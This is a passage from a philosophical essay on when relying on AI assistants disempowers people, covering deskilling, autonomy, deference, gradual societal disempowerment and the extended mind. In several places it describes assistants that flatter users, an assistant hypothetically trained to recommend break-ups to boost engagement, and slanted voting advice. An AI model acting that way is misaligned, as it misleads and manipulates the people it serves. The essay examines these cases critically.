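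Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude and employed two of the four researchers, gives an example closer to the case of the man who asked about his partner. A user in a difficult relationship asks whether their partner is manipulative. If the assistant confirms this without question, it can make the user's beliefs less accurate. If it advises putting self-protection before communication, it can displace what the user values. It may also draft an angry message that the user sends unchanged and later regrets.

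In another of Anthropic's examples of disempowerment, someone thinking of changing jobs sends a cover letter, drafted by Claude, that emphasises qualifications they are not fully confident in over their real motives. By that standard, many cover letters are disempowering, including ones that people write themselves. But Anthropic says that disempowerment is a matter of degree, and a slightly boastful letter presumably involves very little.

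### When losing a skill is disempowering

Sharma and colleagues do not think that losing a skill is disempowering in itself. They give the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. Losing a skill disempowers a person only if the skill is integral to perceiving the world accurately, sensing what matters to them or acting on their values.
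2. For someone who has GPS, celestial navigation is not integral to any of these.
3. So losing it does not disempower that person.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise follows from the definition. If a person's beliefs, judgments and actions are as good as before, nothing the definition covers has got worse. Someone who thinks power also depends on who controls the tool would reject the first premise. For example, a sailor who can find her position only by GPS depends on the people who run the satellites, even if the service never fails.

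The second premise depends on the meaning of "integral". Celestial navigation is a way of perceiving accurately, since a sailor uses it to find out where she is, so it would be integral if every skill that contributes to accurate beliefs were. The premise is true only if "integral" means that a person's beliefs would be worse without the skill, given the tools she actually has. A sailor with a working GPS receiver would have no worse beliefs about her position without celestial navigation, because GPS gives it more exactly than the stars do.

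On this reading, a skill can be integral one day and not the next. A doctor in one of the Polish centres may not need her full unaided skill while the AI system is running. But if her skill has declined and she misses an adenoma in an examination without the system, she falsely believes that the bowel is clear. By the definition, losing the skill has disempowered her. This makes sense for a concept tied to situations, but it means that the rule covers far more ordinary deskilling than the GPS example suggests. It could even cover a cook who can no longer divide fractions and so has a false belief about how much flour to use.

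Igloolik is a stronger counterexample because the GPS receivers there were working, but people still needed traditional skills to notice dangerous ice. For someone who values wayfinding as part of being Inuit, giving up the skill also means no longer acting on that value, even if the receiver never fails.

A person may also need a skill to check the tool. If somebody broadcasts a false satellite signal, the receiver can show a plausible but wrong position. A sailor who can work out her position from the stars might notice the error, which could save the ship, even though her skill contributes nothing when the receiver is right. Whether the skill is integral then depends on how often the tool fails and how much is at stake, much as in the calculation for the doctor.

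These doubts all concern skills for perceiving facts, which a good enough tool can take over. It is less clear that a tool could sense value for someone. An assistant might tell the man, after reading his messages, that he cares more about loyalty than about comfort. He would then have a belief about his values that might be true. But he may know that loyalty matters to him without feeling that it does, just as a person can learn from a friend that a joke is funny without finding it funny. Sharma and colleagues describe valueception as sensing *directly* what matters. If they mean this strictly, no tool can do it for anyone, and losing the capacity always disempowers.

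### Outcomes or capacities

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their statement that situational disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities", which they support with the comment about the forest. The woman can still write a comment that reflects her views, but the one she sent does not, so she is disempowered without having lost any capacity. The example is a good reason to think that people can be disempowered while their capacities are intact, but it gives no reason to think that losing a capacity is harmless.

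Elsewhere Sharma and colleagues rely on capacities themselves, as in their rule about deskilling, which concerns lost skills. They also discuss someone who values deep friendships, understands other people and makes an effort, but whose friends live too far away. This person is still empowered, they write, because what matters is "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond", not whether circumstances let them succeed. Anthropic's summary also uses both approaches. It describes disempowerment as a reduction in people's ability to form beliefs, judge and act, but then defines it by whether their beliefs, judgments and actions get worse.

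Outcomes and capacities usually go together, but not always. Suppose a woman can no longer sense what matters to her. Her AI assistant has read her diaries from before this happened. It tells her the truth about the world, and everything it does for her fits her values, as do the value judgments she repeats from it. The table compares her with three other people.

| Case | Judged by outcomes | Judged by capacities to sense, evaluate and respond |
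|---|---|---|
| A busy woman sends an AI's comment that misstates her view | Disempowered | Not disempowered |
| A sailor with a working GPS forgets how to use the stars | Not disempowered | Not disempowered |
| A man can no longer judge for himself, and his assistant misleads him | Disempowered | Disempowered |
| A woman cannot sense her values, but her assistant always acts on them | Not disempowered | Disempowered |

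Sharma and colleagues write in a footnote that one could treat valueception as a dimension of disempowerment in its own right, but that they focus on its effect on value judgments. This suggests they are best read as saying that a capacity matters because losing it tends to produce bad outcomes, and that the rule about deskilling describes when this happens. The remark about capacity in the friendship example is then a loosely worded way of saying that a person can be empowered in a world that disappoints her. This reading removes the contradiction. It also suits their method, because a single conversation cannot show whether someone's capacity has declined.

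But the woman with the faithful assistant still counts as empowered under the definition, and they probably would not want to say so. They call values "something that each person must discover for themselves" and write that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering the user, "however well-intentioned". Perhaps they think a judgment is authentic only if the person took part in reaching it. That would cover her case, but it adds a condition about how people reach a judgment, while the definition requires only that the judgment fit their values. It would be simpler to add the dimension mentioned in the footnote and count the loss of valueception as disempowering in itself, though researchers would then need a way to measure it.

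A milder version of the problem is probably much more common. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a LessWrong post about the study, wonders how to score good advice that slowly erodes a person's habit of deciding independently. Each such conversation does well if judged by its outcome. The harm appears later, if at all, when the advice is bad or unavailable. One could keep the definition and say that disempowerment begins only then, but preventing it would require looking at the earlier conversations.

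*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* gives priority to capacities, and argues that even an AI that does what its users intend can use up their capacity for future action. But capacity isn't worth much without accurate beliefs. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. That person could do almost anything, but wouldn't know how to do what she wanted.

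### Nearly everyone has some false beliefs

By this definition, nearly everyone is disempowered to some extent, since nearly everyone is wrong about something. Sharma and colleagues can accept this, because they define disempowerment as a matter of degree and judge a conversation by whether it increases it. It also seems reasonable to count only the beliefs that bear on a person's situation, since someone who is wrong about the boiling point of lead can still make a good decision about a forest.

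A more serious objection is that being mistaken is different from losing control. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that false beliefs do not in themselves make a decision any less a person's own. In one example, Seamus grew up in Scotland and knew raccoons only from cartoons, so he thought they were the size of chipmunks. When he met ordinary raccoons in America, he took them for monsters and called the police. Seamus was wrong about raccoons, but nobody else directed his decision to call. Taylor argues that we need facts about Seamus, not about the size of raccoons, to tell whether he directed himself.

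Taylor also compares two doctors who each tell a patient that a drug for high blood pressure has no sexual side effects. One doctor knows this is false and lies so that the patient will take the drug, while the other believes the claim. Both patients form the same false belief and take the drug. Taylor thinks only the patient who was lied to has lost autonomy, because his doctor made the decision for him. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, the two patients are equally disempowered.

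The definition is still useful, because both patients end up with a side effect they wanted to avoid. But it cannot distinguish a wrong bus time from a deliberate lie, which is an important difference to someone worried about losing control to AI. Taylor's approach is also difficult to apply here, because it depends on whether the adviser intends to control the decision. Suppose an assistant's training rewarded agreeable answers, and as a result it tells the man that his partner is selfish. It may be neither lying like the first doctor nor making an innocent mistake like the second. An outcome definition at least allows researchers to study the effect without first settling what the assistant intends.

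### Nobody else can see a person's values

An observer cannot look up what a person values. Ahlin (2017) argues in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires* that no method can reliably show an observer whether someone's desire is authentic. He imagines Anna, a ballet dancer who loves dancing more than anything else and has injured her leg. A minor operation would remove the risk of an amputation that would end her career. She understands this and nobody is pressuring her, but she refuses the operation. Her doctor thinks the refusal is out of character.

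The doctor would look for different things under different theories of authenticity. On one kind of theory, Anna's desire is authentic if she would approve of it once she knew exactly why she had it. But such full self-knowledge is hypothetical, and even if Anna reached it, her doctor could not tell. On another kind, the desire must come from a process that Anna controlled, but people can rarely fully explain where a desire came from. On a third, the desire must fit with her other desires and her life story. Her refusal fits badly, but she may have discovered in hospital that she was tired of dancing.

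Observers also tend to assume that other people's true selves share their values. *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* (Chambers, 2025) describes a large online study in which Lee and Feldman repeated two experiments from 2014. Participants, both liberal and conservative, thought a change in someone's behaviour reflected the person's true self more when the change was morally good or when it matched their own political views. A conservationist who rated conversations about the forest might therefore think that someone who came to favour development had been manipulated, but that someone who came to favour conservation had discovered what they really valued.

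Ahlin (2018) later offered a partial solution in *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?*, arguing that signs of inauthenticity are easier to observe than signs of authenticity. Ahlin proposes that observers presume a desire is authentic unless they have sufficient reason to think the person would disapprove of it on informed and critical reflection. They have such a reason to the extent that the desire has causes alien to the person and departs from their settled ways of thinking and reacting. Ahlin restricts this proposal to people who want to live by prevailing standards, and to desires that are seriously undesirable by those standards. Supporting a housing development is not seriously undesirable by those standards, so the proposal gives an observer no grounds for calling the woman's judgment inauthentic, though she may still call it that herself.

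Sharma and colleagues treat remarks such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said" as signs that disempowerment has occurred. This is better than having a stranger guess at someone's values, but regret is ambiguous. A man who sends a message written by an AI and gets a furious reply may regret it because it failed, even if it expressed exactly what he valued. A lack of regret doesn't prove much either, because people may never notice that a judgment was not theirs, or may not return to tell the assistant.

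For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential. Their example is a doctor who controls access to prescription drugs and also shapes how the patient understands the illness. This arrangement could disempower the patient, but it does so only if the doctor's actions depart from what the patient considers in their interest. An observer can see the potential without knowing the patient's values, but a patient with an excellent doctor may look the same as a patient with a dishonest one.

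### Deference, changed behaviour and lost agency

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by its outcomes, so they do not object to deference itself. Children rightly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes enter relationships in which someone else has authority. A novice who vows obedience to an abbot is disempowered only if obedience leads her to false beliefs, value judgments that are not her own or actions that do not fit her values. They are more concerned about deference when people have not given informed consent or have no safeguards.

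This definition also excludes changes in behaviour alone, since most technology is meant to change what people do. A woman who now uses her phone instead of a map would be disempowered only if the change made her beliefs less accurate or her actions less true to her values.

Agency, the ability to act effectively in the world, is also different from situational empowerment. If Rogers's student had passed chemistry and become a successful surgeon to fulfill his parents' ambition, he would have plenty of agency but would be living by values that were not his. The prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is situationally empowered, even though he has very little agency. This is surprising because people would ordinarily call the surgeon the more powerful of the two.

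Small failures can add up to a loss of control in the ordinary sense. Someone who acts on a value judgment that isn't theirs changes their own circumstances, then makes their next decision in those new circumstances. If the man leaves his partner for a reason that isn't his own, he may take a job in another city because nothing keeps him at home, and make friends there who know him only as someone who puts work first. Sharma and colleagues compare this to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades.

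### From one person to a society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the word differently in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that two of the four people who wrote the definition also worked on. By "disempowered" they mean "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They argue that humanity could reach this state without any AI seizing power, as AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government.

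They start by claiming that these systems serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems depend on people. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms must hire people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Even harmful ideologies have needed enough living followers to spread.

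If AI does the work, this second source of influence shrinks. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Changes in one system also weaken the others, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend that money to influence laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence from an absolute one. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever, but their share of influence over what happens shrinks. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce and share more art than before but have little influence within modern states. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford land, energy or food.

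The argument depends heavily on the claim that people keep influence only while others need their work. Pensioners who live on investments do no work but still control resources, and ownership of AI companies could in principle put everyone in a similar position. Kulveit and colleagues accept that investments or public payments might keep people prosperous, but expect AI systems to make a growing share of the decisions anyway. They give reasons for this but no measurements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that the scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

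*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI alone would not be enough. At the scale of a society, this resembles the difference between delegating a task and being unable to take it back.

Sharma and colleagues think that individual cases could contribute to the larger process. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams are faster but their output reflects values that their human members don't hold, they would still win the work, and more and more of what a society makes would no longer reflect what its members care about. The larger process could also contribute to individual cases, because people with less influence over the economy and government have fewer ways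 to act on their values.

Culture may be the closest connection. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state, so AI's influence on culture spreads to them too. It cites the political effects of social media algorithms as evidence. But an algorithm that chooses which posts people see is quite different from an assistant that answers a moral question. A shift in one user's values also matters to a society only if many other people's values shift in the same direction.

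Either kind of disempowerment could also occur without the other. Sharma and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A citizen might understand her position perfectly and vote according to her own values in a country whose government no longer needs her work or taxes. Conversely, many people might send break-up messages they don't mean while humans still run every company and ministry.

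## Other places to draw the line

Sharma and colleagues judge delegation by what a person ends up believing, judging and doing. Philosophers and AI researchers have also tried to draw the line by what people hand over, which capacities they stop using, whether they approve of the arrangement, or who controls the tool. A fifth position is that a tool can be part of its user's mind, in which case relying on it may not be delegation.

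### Means and ends

A simple rule is to let a machine decide how to pursue a goal, but never which goal to pursue. Gutoreva and colleagues propose a similar division of labour. People would set goals, interpret the context and make any decision that depends on values, while AI systems would find patterns in large amounts of data, estimate probabilities and explore alternatives.

A user who still chooses the goal can check whether a proposed means would achieve it, even if the machine has far more information about how to do so. The rule is also easy to apply, because a person can usually tell whether a request includes a goal.

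But choosing a means often settles an end too, as when a route planner picks a fast route over a scenic one. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan a cheap family holiday. Camping, a package deal in Spain and two weeks at her sister's might all be cheap enough, but they would be very different holidays, and an assistant that picks one has to use some standard besides price.

People may not know they have such a standard until something violates it. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes a construction project manager with fifteen years of experience who watched a language model analyse a complex coordination problem and draft a reply in seconds. "That's not my voice," the manager said. "People will know I didn't write this." The draft may well have met the stated goal of dealing with the problem. But the manager also wanted to sound like the person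 his colleagues knew, and he may not have thought of that before seeing the draft.

A defender of the rule can narrow it so that people hand over only choices between means whose side effects they don't care about, and ask the assistant to show them the rest. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest requirements that would help, such as making AI systems justify their suggestions and signal uncertainty. The narrower rule works well for tax forms and most car journeys. With the holiday, though, the woman has to work out which differences matter to her before she knows what she can delegate, and that was a large part of the job she wanted to hand over.

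### Which capacities people stop using

In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* (The Atlantic, October 2025, also titled "The Age of De-Skilling"), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah focuses on the kind of ability that fades. He thinks most deskilling is benign. Hardly anyone needs to send telegraph code, and few people miss scrubbing laundry by hand. He calls deskilling erosive when basic mental or perceptual abilities waste away with no compensating gain. For example, an airline pilot may spend thousands of hours supervising the autopilot, then freeze when it fails. The Polish doctors' decline may not be erosive by that definition, because AI raised detection rates by roughly 20% in pooled data on 24,000 patients that Appiah cites.

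Appiah worries most about "constitutive" deskilling, the loss of capacities that make people human, such as judgment, imagination, empathy and a feel for meaning and proportion. People use judgment and empathy every day, so they cannot leave them to a few specialists the way a fleet can leave the sextant to a few sailors. Appiah expects any such loss to be gradual, as people learn to frame questions to suit a system and to choose from the plausible replies it offers. Conversation might become shallower, and people might lose patience with ambiguity.

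The philosopher Shannon Vallor had earlier raised a similar worry, called moral deskilling. Vallor argues that people develop moral skills through practice, much as they learn a craft, so a technology that takes away the practice can take away the skill. This makes moral judgment look more like other skills than Appiah's account does, since someone who lost it through disuse might recover it by practicing again.

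Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give another reason to treat judgment differently. A military targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants as legitimate targets and still miss something that makes it wrong to attack them. They think nobody can write down rules for noticing such things, because otherwise engineers would probably have programmed them in. But many AI systems learn from data rather than written rules, as Wood and Rebera explain. A machine may be able to learn from examples what nobody can put into rules, such as how to recognise a face. Appiah's argument avoids this problem, because people who stopped using their judgment would change even if the machine judged better than they did.

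Somebody has to decide which capacities are constitutive, and one of Appiah's examples shows how hard that is. In the 1970s, the Greek men who worked in a Boston bakery judged by sight and smell when the bread was ready, and they took pride in their craft. By the 1990s, their successors were tapping icons on a touch screen. The bread was still good, but the workers knew they weren't really bakers. Appiah also sees benefits in the change, because the old ovens had burned the men's arms and the new system let a wider range of people do the job, though for lower wages. Yet baking had been part of who the older men were. An elder in Igloolik might also count wayfinding as constitutive, while a professor in New York might not.

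It is also awkward to single out some capacities as the ones that make people human, because a woman whose brain injury has left her with poor judgment is no less human than anyone else.

One answer is to decide which capacities to protect by what people need them for. People who can no longer tell what matters may not see that this ability matters, and so may never try to get it back, whereas someone who has forgotten how to use a sextant can still decide whether to relearn it. Appiah comes close to this answer at the end of the essay, where he says the one skill people must not lose is knowing which skills matter. This argument for protecting judgment doesn't depend on a theory of human nature. It is weaker for empathy and imagination, although both probably help people judge well.

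It may also be impossible to keep judgment while handing over everything else. Rousse and Scapini define discernment as the capacity to tell what is worth doing and to distinguish good work from passable work. They argue that people should not turn judgment over to machines, but they think people acquire it through experience. An experienced nurse may notice from a patient's breathing or colour that something is wrong before the monitors register it. A trainee who leaves all the routine work to AI and keeps only the judging may never learn to do this. Rousse and Scapini worry that AI is already eroding the entry-level jobs in which people gain such experience. They propose apprenticeships in which novices use AI under a human mentor, but describe this proposal as exploratory.

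### Approval on reflection

Another approach relies on the judgment of the person delegating. Under this approach, handing over a decision is fine if the person would approve of doing so on reflection and can withdraw. The test comes from theories of autonomy, where autonomy means acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Harry Frankfurt treats a preference as autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. A smoker's craving for a cigarette would fail this test if she wished she didn't have it. Gerald Dworkin requires that people reflect without manipulation, coercion or similar obstacles, a condition that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* calls "procedural independence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral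 and Political Philosophy* explains that Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires, and asked only that they be able to question whether they do. On John Christman's account, a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how she came to have it.

How a desire arose matters because a hypnotist could implant both the desire and wholehearted approval of it. Someone whose desires have shifted over months of talking to an AI assistant might also approve of them wholeheartedly. Christman's test is how that person would feel if they read back through the conversations and saw how the change came about. If they felt that the assistant had steered them, the new desires would fail the test.

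These theories don't require people to hold particular values. A nun can be as autonomous as an entrepreneur, and no one else may overrule either of them for their own good.

But some influences may shape people too deeply for them to notice. The philosopher Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well at college and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. Benson thinks she would probably not have resisted the fashion industry's norms even if she had watched herself absorb them. A person who has asked an AI assistant for advice since childhood could be in a similar position, with no earlier outlook from which to object.

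### The deferential wife

In 1973, Thomas Hill described what has become the standard problem case. A wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to entertain, and willingly moves to a new city for his job, treating her own friendships as insignificant. She tends not to form interests, values or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them less important than his. She is glad and proud to serve him.

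In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett asks readers to suppose that nobody forces the deferential wife to defer, and that she would choose to do so even if she had good alternatives. She may have thought carefully about her duties and concluded that this is how a wife should live. She identifies with her deference, so she passes Frankfurt's test. She may well pass Christman's too, since she could have acquired her values the way other people acquire theirs. If her beliefs are true, Sharma and colleagues would not call her disempowered either, because her judgments and actions fit her values. Many people still feel that she doesn't run her own life.

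One could say that her values are wrong. Hill thought she lacked self-respect because she did not treat herself as a moral equal. But Garnett points out that having bad values is not the same as failing to govern oneself, so anyone who gives this answer has to explain how the two are connected.

Andrea Westlund suggests that autonomous people hold themselves answerable to outside criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts her example of two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place in life. One is prepared to consider and answer other people's criticisms, even if they never convince her, and the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. Hill's wife would almost certainly fail this test, because any answer she gave would rest on her husband's reasons.

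In Garnett's account, the problem is the wife's relation to her husband. The mere fact that he wants something gives her a very strong reason to do it, whatever it is. If he had wanted different guests, she would have invited them just as willingly. A robber's threat likewise gives the victim a strong reason to do whatever the robber demands, but the wife defers to her husband without any threat.

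Following an expert is different, because the follower relies on the expert's judgment rather than on what the expert wants. Garnett imagines a patient whose doctor strongly recommends medicine X. While the doctor is away, the patient sees an email on the doctor's computer showing that the doctor has a vendetta against the patient, wants X to do harm, and thinks medicine Y would be best. A patient who trusts the doctor's expertise will now take Y.

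Most people who follow an AI assistant's advice are presumably relying on its judgment, so Garnett's argument doesn't directly apply to them. Garnett accepts that deferring to someone's judgment can also undermine autonomy, but leaves open when it does. Still, the vendetta example suggests asking what the man who asked about his partner would do if he learned that the company behind the assistant had trained it to recommend break-ups because single people chat more. If he then disregarded the advice, he had been relying on the assistant's judgment, but if he obeyed it anyway, he would be deferring to the company much as the wife defers to her husband.

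Defenders of the approval test can also draw much of their reply from Garnett. The wife's choice to defer can be fully her own, even though the life she chooses involves less self-government than other lives. Marilyn Friedman similarly counts such choices as autonomous, but to a lower degree. This view does not entitle outsiders to overrule the wife, though it does imply that she has given something up.

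The condition that the wife can withdraw is harder to meet than it looks. She is free to leave, but someone who hardly forms values of her own may never find a reason to. Similarly, a user can delete an AI app in seconds, but they need a standard that did not come from the app to decide that they should.

### Who can change the tool

Some writers draw the line according to who has power over the tool. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when somebody else is able to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By the same reasoning, someone who relies on an AI assistant for important decisions is at the mercy of the company that runs it, however good the advice. For instance, OpenAI, not ChatGPT's users, decided to release the April 2025 update that made the assistant more flattering, and later to withdraw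 it.

In *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) similarly points out that the companies that decide what a phone does have their own interests, such as continuing to collect users' data. Stronge compares Google to a private gas supplier that charges for part of people's thinking instead of their heating. The paper's proposed remedies include AI that runs on people's own devices and a public AI agency modelled on a public health service.

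But GPS also has an operator, the US government, which deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. A city driver therefore depends on people who could change her tool at will, yet hardly anyone would say she has lost control of her choices. Most people depend on their electricity supplier in much the same way.

A defender of Pettit's idea can answer this objection by asking how freely an operator can act and what it can control. Many phones now also use European, Russian or Chinese satellites, and a driver can read road signs. An operator that degrades the signal can make her late, but can't change whom she wants to visit. The operator of an AI assistant can change what the assistant tells people about marriage or religion, and a user with no view of her own to compare with the answer might not notice. But this reply relies on a judgment about which choices matter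 most, which a theory of power alone does not provide.

Power also cannot explain every case. Garnett notes that the husband may have no legal or social means of coercing his wife, in which case he does not dominate her in Pettit's sense. Similarly, someone could run a freely available AI model on her own laptop, where no company can alter it, and still defer to it on every question in her life.

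Marina Oshana goes further than Pettit, holding that people are autonomous only if they actually control the important matters in their lives. She thinks the wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". She also thinks a newly released prisoner who would prefer to return to prison can still be autonomous. Some critics think it is disrespectful to contradict a competent woman's assessment of her life. A contented user of an AI assistant could make the same complaint about being told they lack autonomy.

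### Tools as part of the mind

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) reject the assumption, common to every position so far, that the tool lies outside the mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often use the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when part of it happens outside.

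Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga seems to have believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto already believed it too.

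If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto has not handed his memory over to anything. Taking away his notebook to see how he manages alone would be like testing Inga after removing part of her brain. One could say the same about experiments in which people did worse after researchers withdrew an AI assistant. A notebook can get lost, but Clark and Chalmers reply that brains also lose capacities temporarily, for instance during sleep or intoxication. In their view, a tool is reliable enough if it is generally there when its user needs it.

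A tool must be more than reliable to become part of the mind. *Reclaim your extended mind*, on the blog metacircuits, quotes four conditions from Clark and Chalmers, whose example is a man named Otto and his notebook. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant. He can easily get the information in it, and he accepts that information automatically. He also consciously accepted it at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

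An AI assistant can be as constant and convenient as a notebook, but accepting its answers automatically is close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Otto can accept his notebook entries without thinking because he thought about them when he wrote them down, whereas a person who automatically accepts an assistant's new answer has never thought about it. New answers, like GPS directions, therefore fail the condition that the person accepted the information in the past.

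One could drop that condition, since people have plenty of beliefs they never consciously accepted. Even then, it would be strange to say that the man who asked whether to leave his partner had believed all along that he should. The address was in Otto's notebook before he looked, so it makes sense to say that he already believed it. But the assistant produced its answer only after the man typed his question, and might have given another if he had worded it differently.

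Unlike a notebook, an AI assistant also has tendencies, which its developers trained into it. A defender of Clark and Chalmers could reply that people don't choose their own brain's tendencies either. But a person's tendencies develop partly through her own experience, and no company can replace them overnight.

A better answer probably treats different parts of the assistant differently. A store of the user's own notes, plans and past decisions could be part of her mind, as Otto's notebook is part of his. The part that generates new advice is more like an adviser. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces a separate concept for generative AI, using drawing and writing as examples. It also discusses issues including authenticity, unequal power and alienation.

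Counting a tool as part of the mind does not make it safe to rely on. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who has the wrong address in his notebook and walks to 51st Street. He wrote it down by mistake, but someone else could have put it there on purpose. New Scientist describes a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When an extra word appeared on the list, they were highly confident that it had been there all along. According to the same article, Clark worries that people who extend their minds into online services are vulnerable to losing them in a power cut or cyberattack.

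Stronge concludes that control matters more if tools are part of the mind, and quotes Chalmers's remark that stealing a smartphone would then be closer to assault than to theft.

### Where the five positions disagree

The table applies all five positions to the same five cases: the woman following GPS, the man who has decided to leave his partner and sends an AI's break-up message unchanged, a woman with a brain injury who knows what she wants to get done but not where to start, a man who thinks for a year before vowing to obey a spiritual teacher, and a woman who asks an AI how to vote.

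| Case | Means and ends | Kind of capacity | Approval on reflection | Power | Part of the mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS to a friend's address | Fine | Fine | Fine | Mostly fine, as there are alternatives | No, an ordinary tool |
| AI-written break-up message | Fine, if the wording is only a means | Doubtful, as finding the words takes empathy | Fine, if he stands by the words | Mostly fine, as he could write it himself | No, the text is new |
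| Impaired planner asking what to do first | Fine, if she has set the goals | Doubtful, but she has little of the capacity to lose | Fine | Worrying, as she needs it every day | Yes, for the part that stores her own plans |
| Willing disciple | Not fine | Not fine | Fine, if he could still see a reason to leave | Worrying, unless rules bind the teacher | No, the teacher's orders are new |
| AI advice on how to vote | Fine, if she supplies the priorities | Doubtful, if she always asks | Fine, if nobody has slanted the advice | Worrying, as one company may advise many voters | No, the advice is new |

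No position rules out GPS, but that is a weak test, since few people would take a criterion seriously if it did.

The woman with the brain injury is a harder case. Deciding what comes first takes a sense of proportion, which is on Appiah's list of constitutive capacities. But she has already lost much of hers to the injury, and with an assistant she does more of what she cares about. A sensible version of the capacity test has to allow for this, though if she is still recovering, doing some of the planning herself may help. Someone concerned with power will worry that she depends on a company every day. The remedy is to let her keep the service and ensure that nobody can change it or switch it off without her consent.

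Her question also shows that a request about means can include one about ends. If she asks whether to ring her daughter or pay the electricity bill first, the answer may depend on deadlines, which the assistant can look up. But if the assistant always puts bills before her daughter, it is also setting her priorities. Damasio's patient Elliot could list his options but found that none stood out, so if he had asked the same question, he would also have been asking the assistant to decide what should matter to him.

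The disciple clearly passes only the approval test. He could say that holiness is his goal and obedience only the means, but if people can describe their goals that broadly, almost any surrender will count as delegating the means. Joseph Raz's theory of authority could instead justify his obedience if it helps him act on the reasons that apply to him. Westlund would ask whether he can still listen to a critic and answer for himself. If he vowed to obey an AI instead, he might approve just as sincerely, but the company that runs it could replace it without telling him.

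Considering power makes the biggest difference in the voting case. The woman may state her priorities, get what looks like a fair comparison of the candidates, and approve of the process. But if millions of people consult the same assistant, a slight slant in its answers could change an election's result without any of them noticing. Someone who applied the other tests to one voter at a time would probably miss this.

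Some of these disagreements may arise because the positions concern different things. Catriona Mackenzie has suggested that autonomy has several dimensions, including having the opportunity to act on important decisions, having the skills to make them, and seeing oneself as entitled to make them. The disciple might then have the skills to run his own life but lack the opportunity, while the woman with the brain injury has the opportunity but lacks some of the skills. This removes the need for a single test that fits every case, but it leaves open how much each dimension should count when they conflict.

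The five positions focus almost entirely on the person using the tool. But the partner who receives the man's break-up message may take its wording as evidence of how he feels and how much thought he gave to telling her. He might mislead her even if he stands by every sentence.

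## Letting an AI decide because it predicts one's choices well

Many objections to relying on an AI assistant assume that it will misjudge its user, but suppose it doesn't. A woman's assistant has ten years of her messages, purchases and diary entries, and she tests it on a hundred decisions, from which sofa to buy to whether to lend her brother money. She makes each decision quickly, then thinks about it for a week and decides again. Her quick decisions match her considered ones 80 times, while the assistant's match them 95 times, partly because it has learned that she says yes to things when she is tired. Why shouldn't she let it decide from now on?

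The argument for doing so is short:

1. All that matters about a person's choice is how well it fits their values.
2. The assistant's choices fit this woman's values better than her own do.
3. So she loses nothing that matters by letting it choose.

The usual complaints don't apply here. The standard is still hers, so this is not obviously wholesale outsourcing, and by Sharma and colleagues' definition she would probably be less disempowered than before. The argument is also valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is false.

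### When Raz thinks people should defer

The philosopher Joseph Raz accepts much of this. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks how it can ever be right to submit one's own judgment to someone else's, and sets two conditions. First, a person must act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she tries to follow the authority than if she doesn't. Second, on the question at hand, acting well on those reasons must matter more than deciding for herself.

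Rules about the safety of medicines usually meet both conditions. Experts know more about which drugs are dangerous, and hardly anyone needs to work this out personally. Raz writes that the decision to undergo a particular treatment is different, because people may well feel that they must make it themselves.

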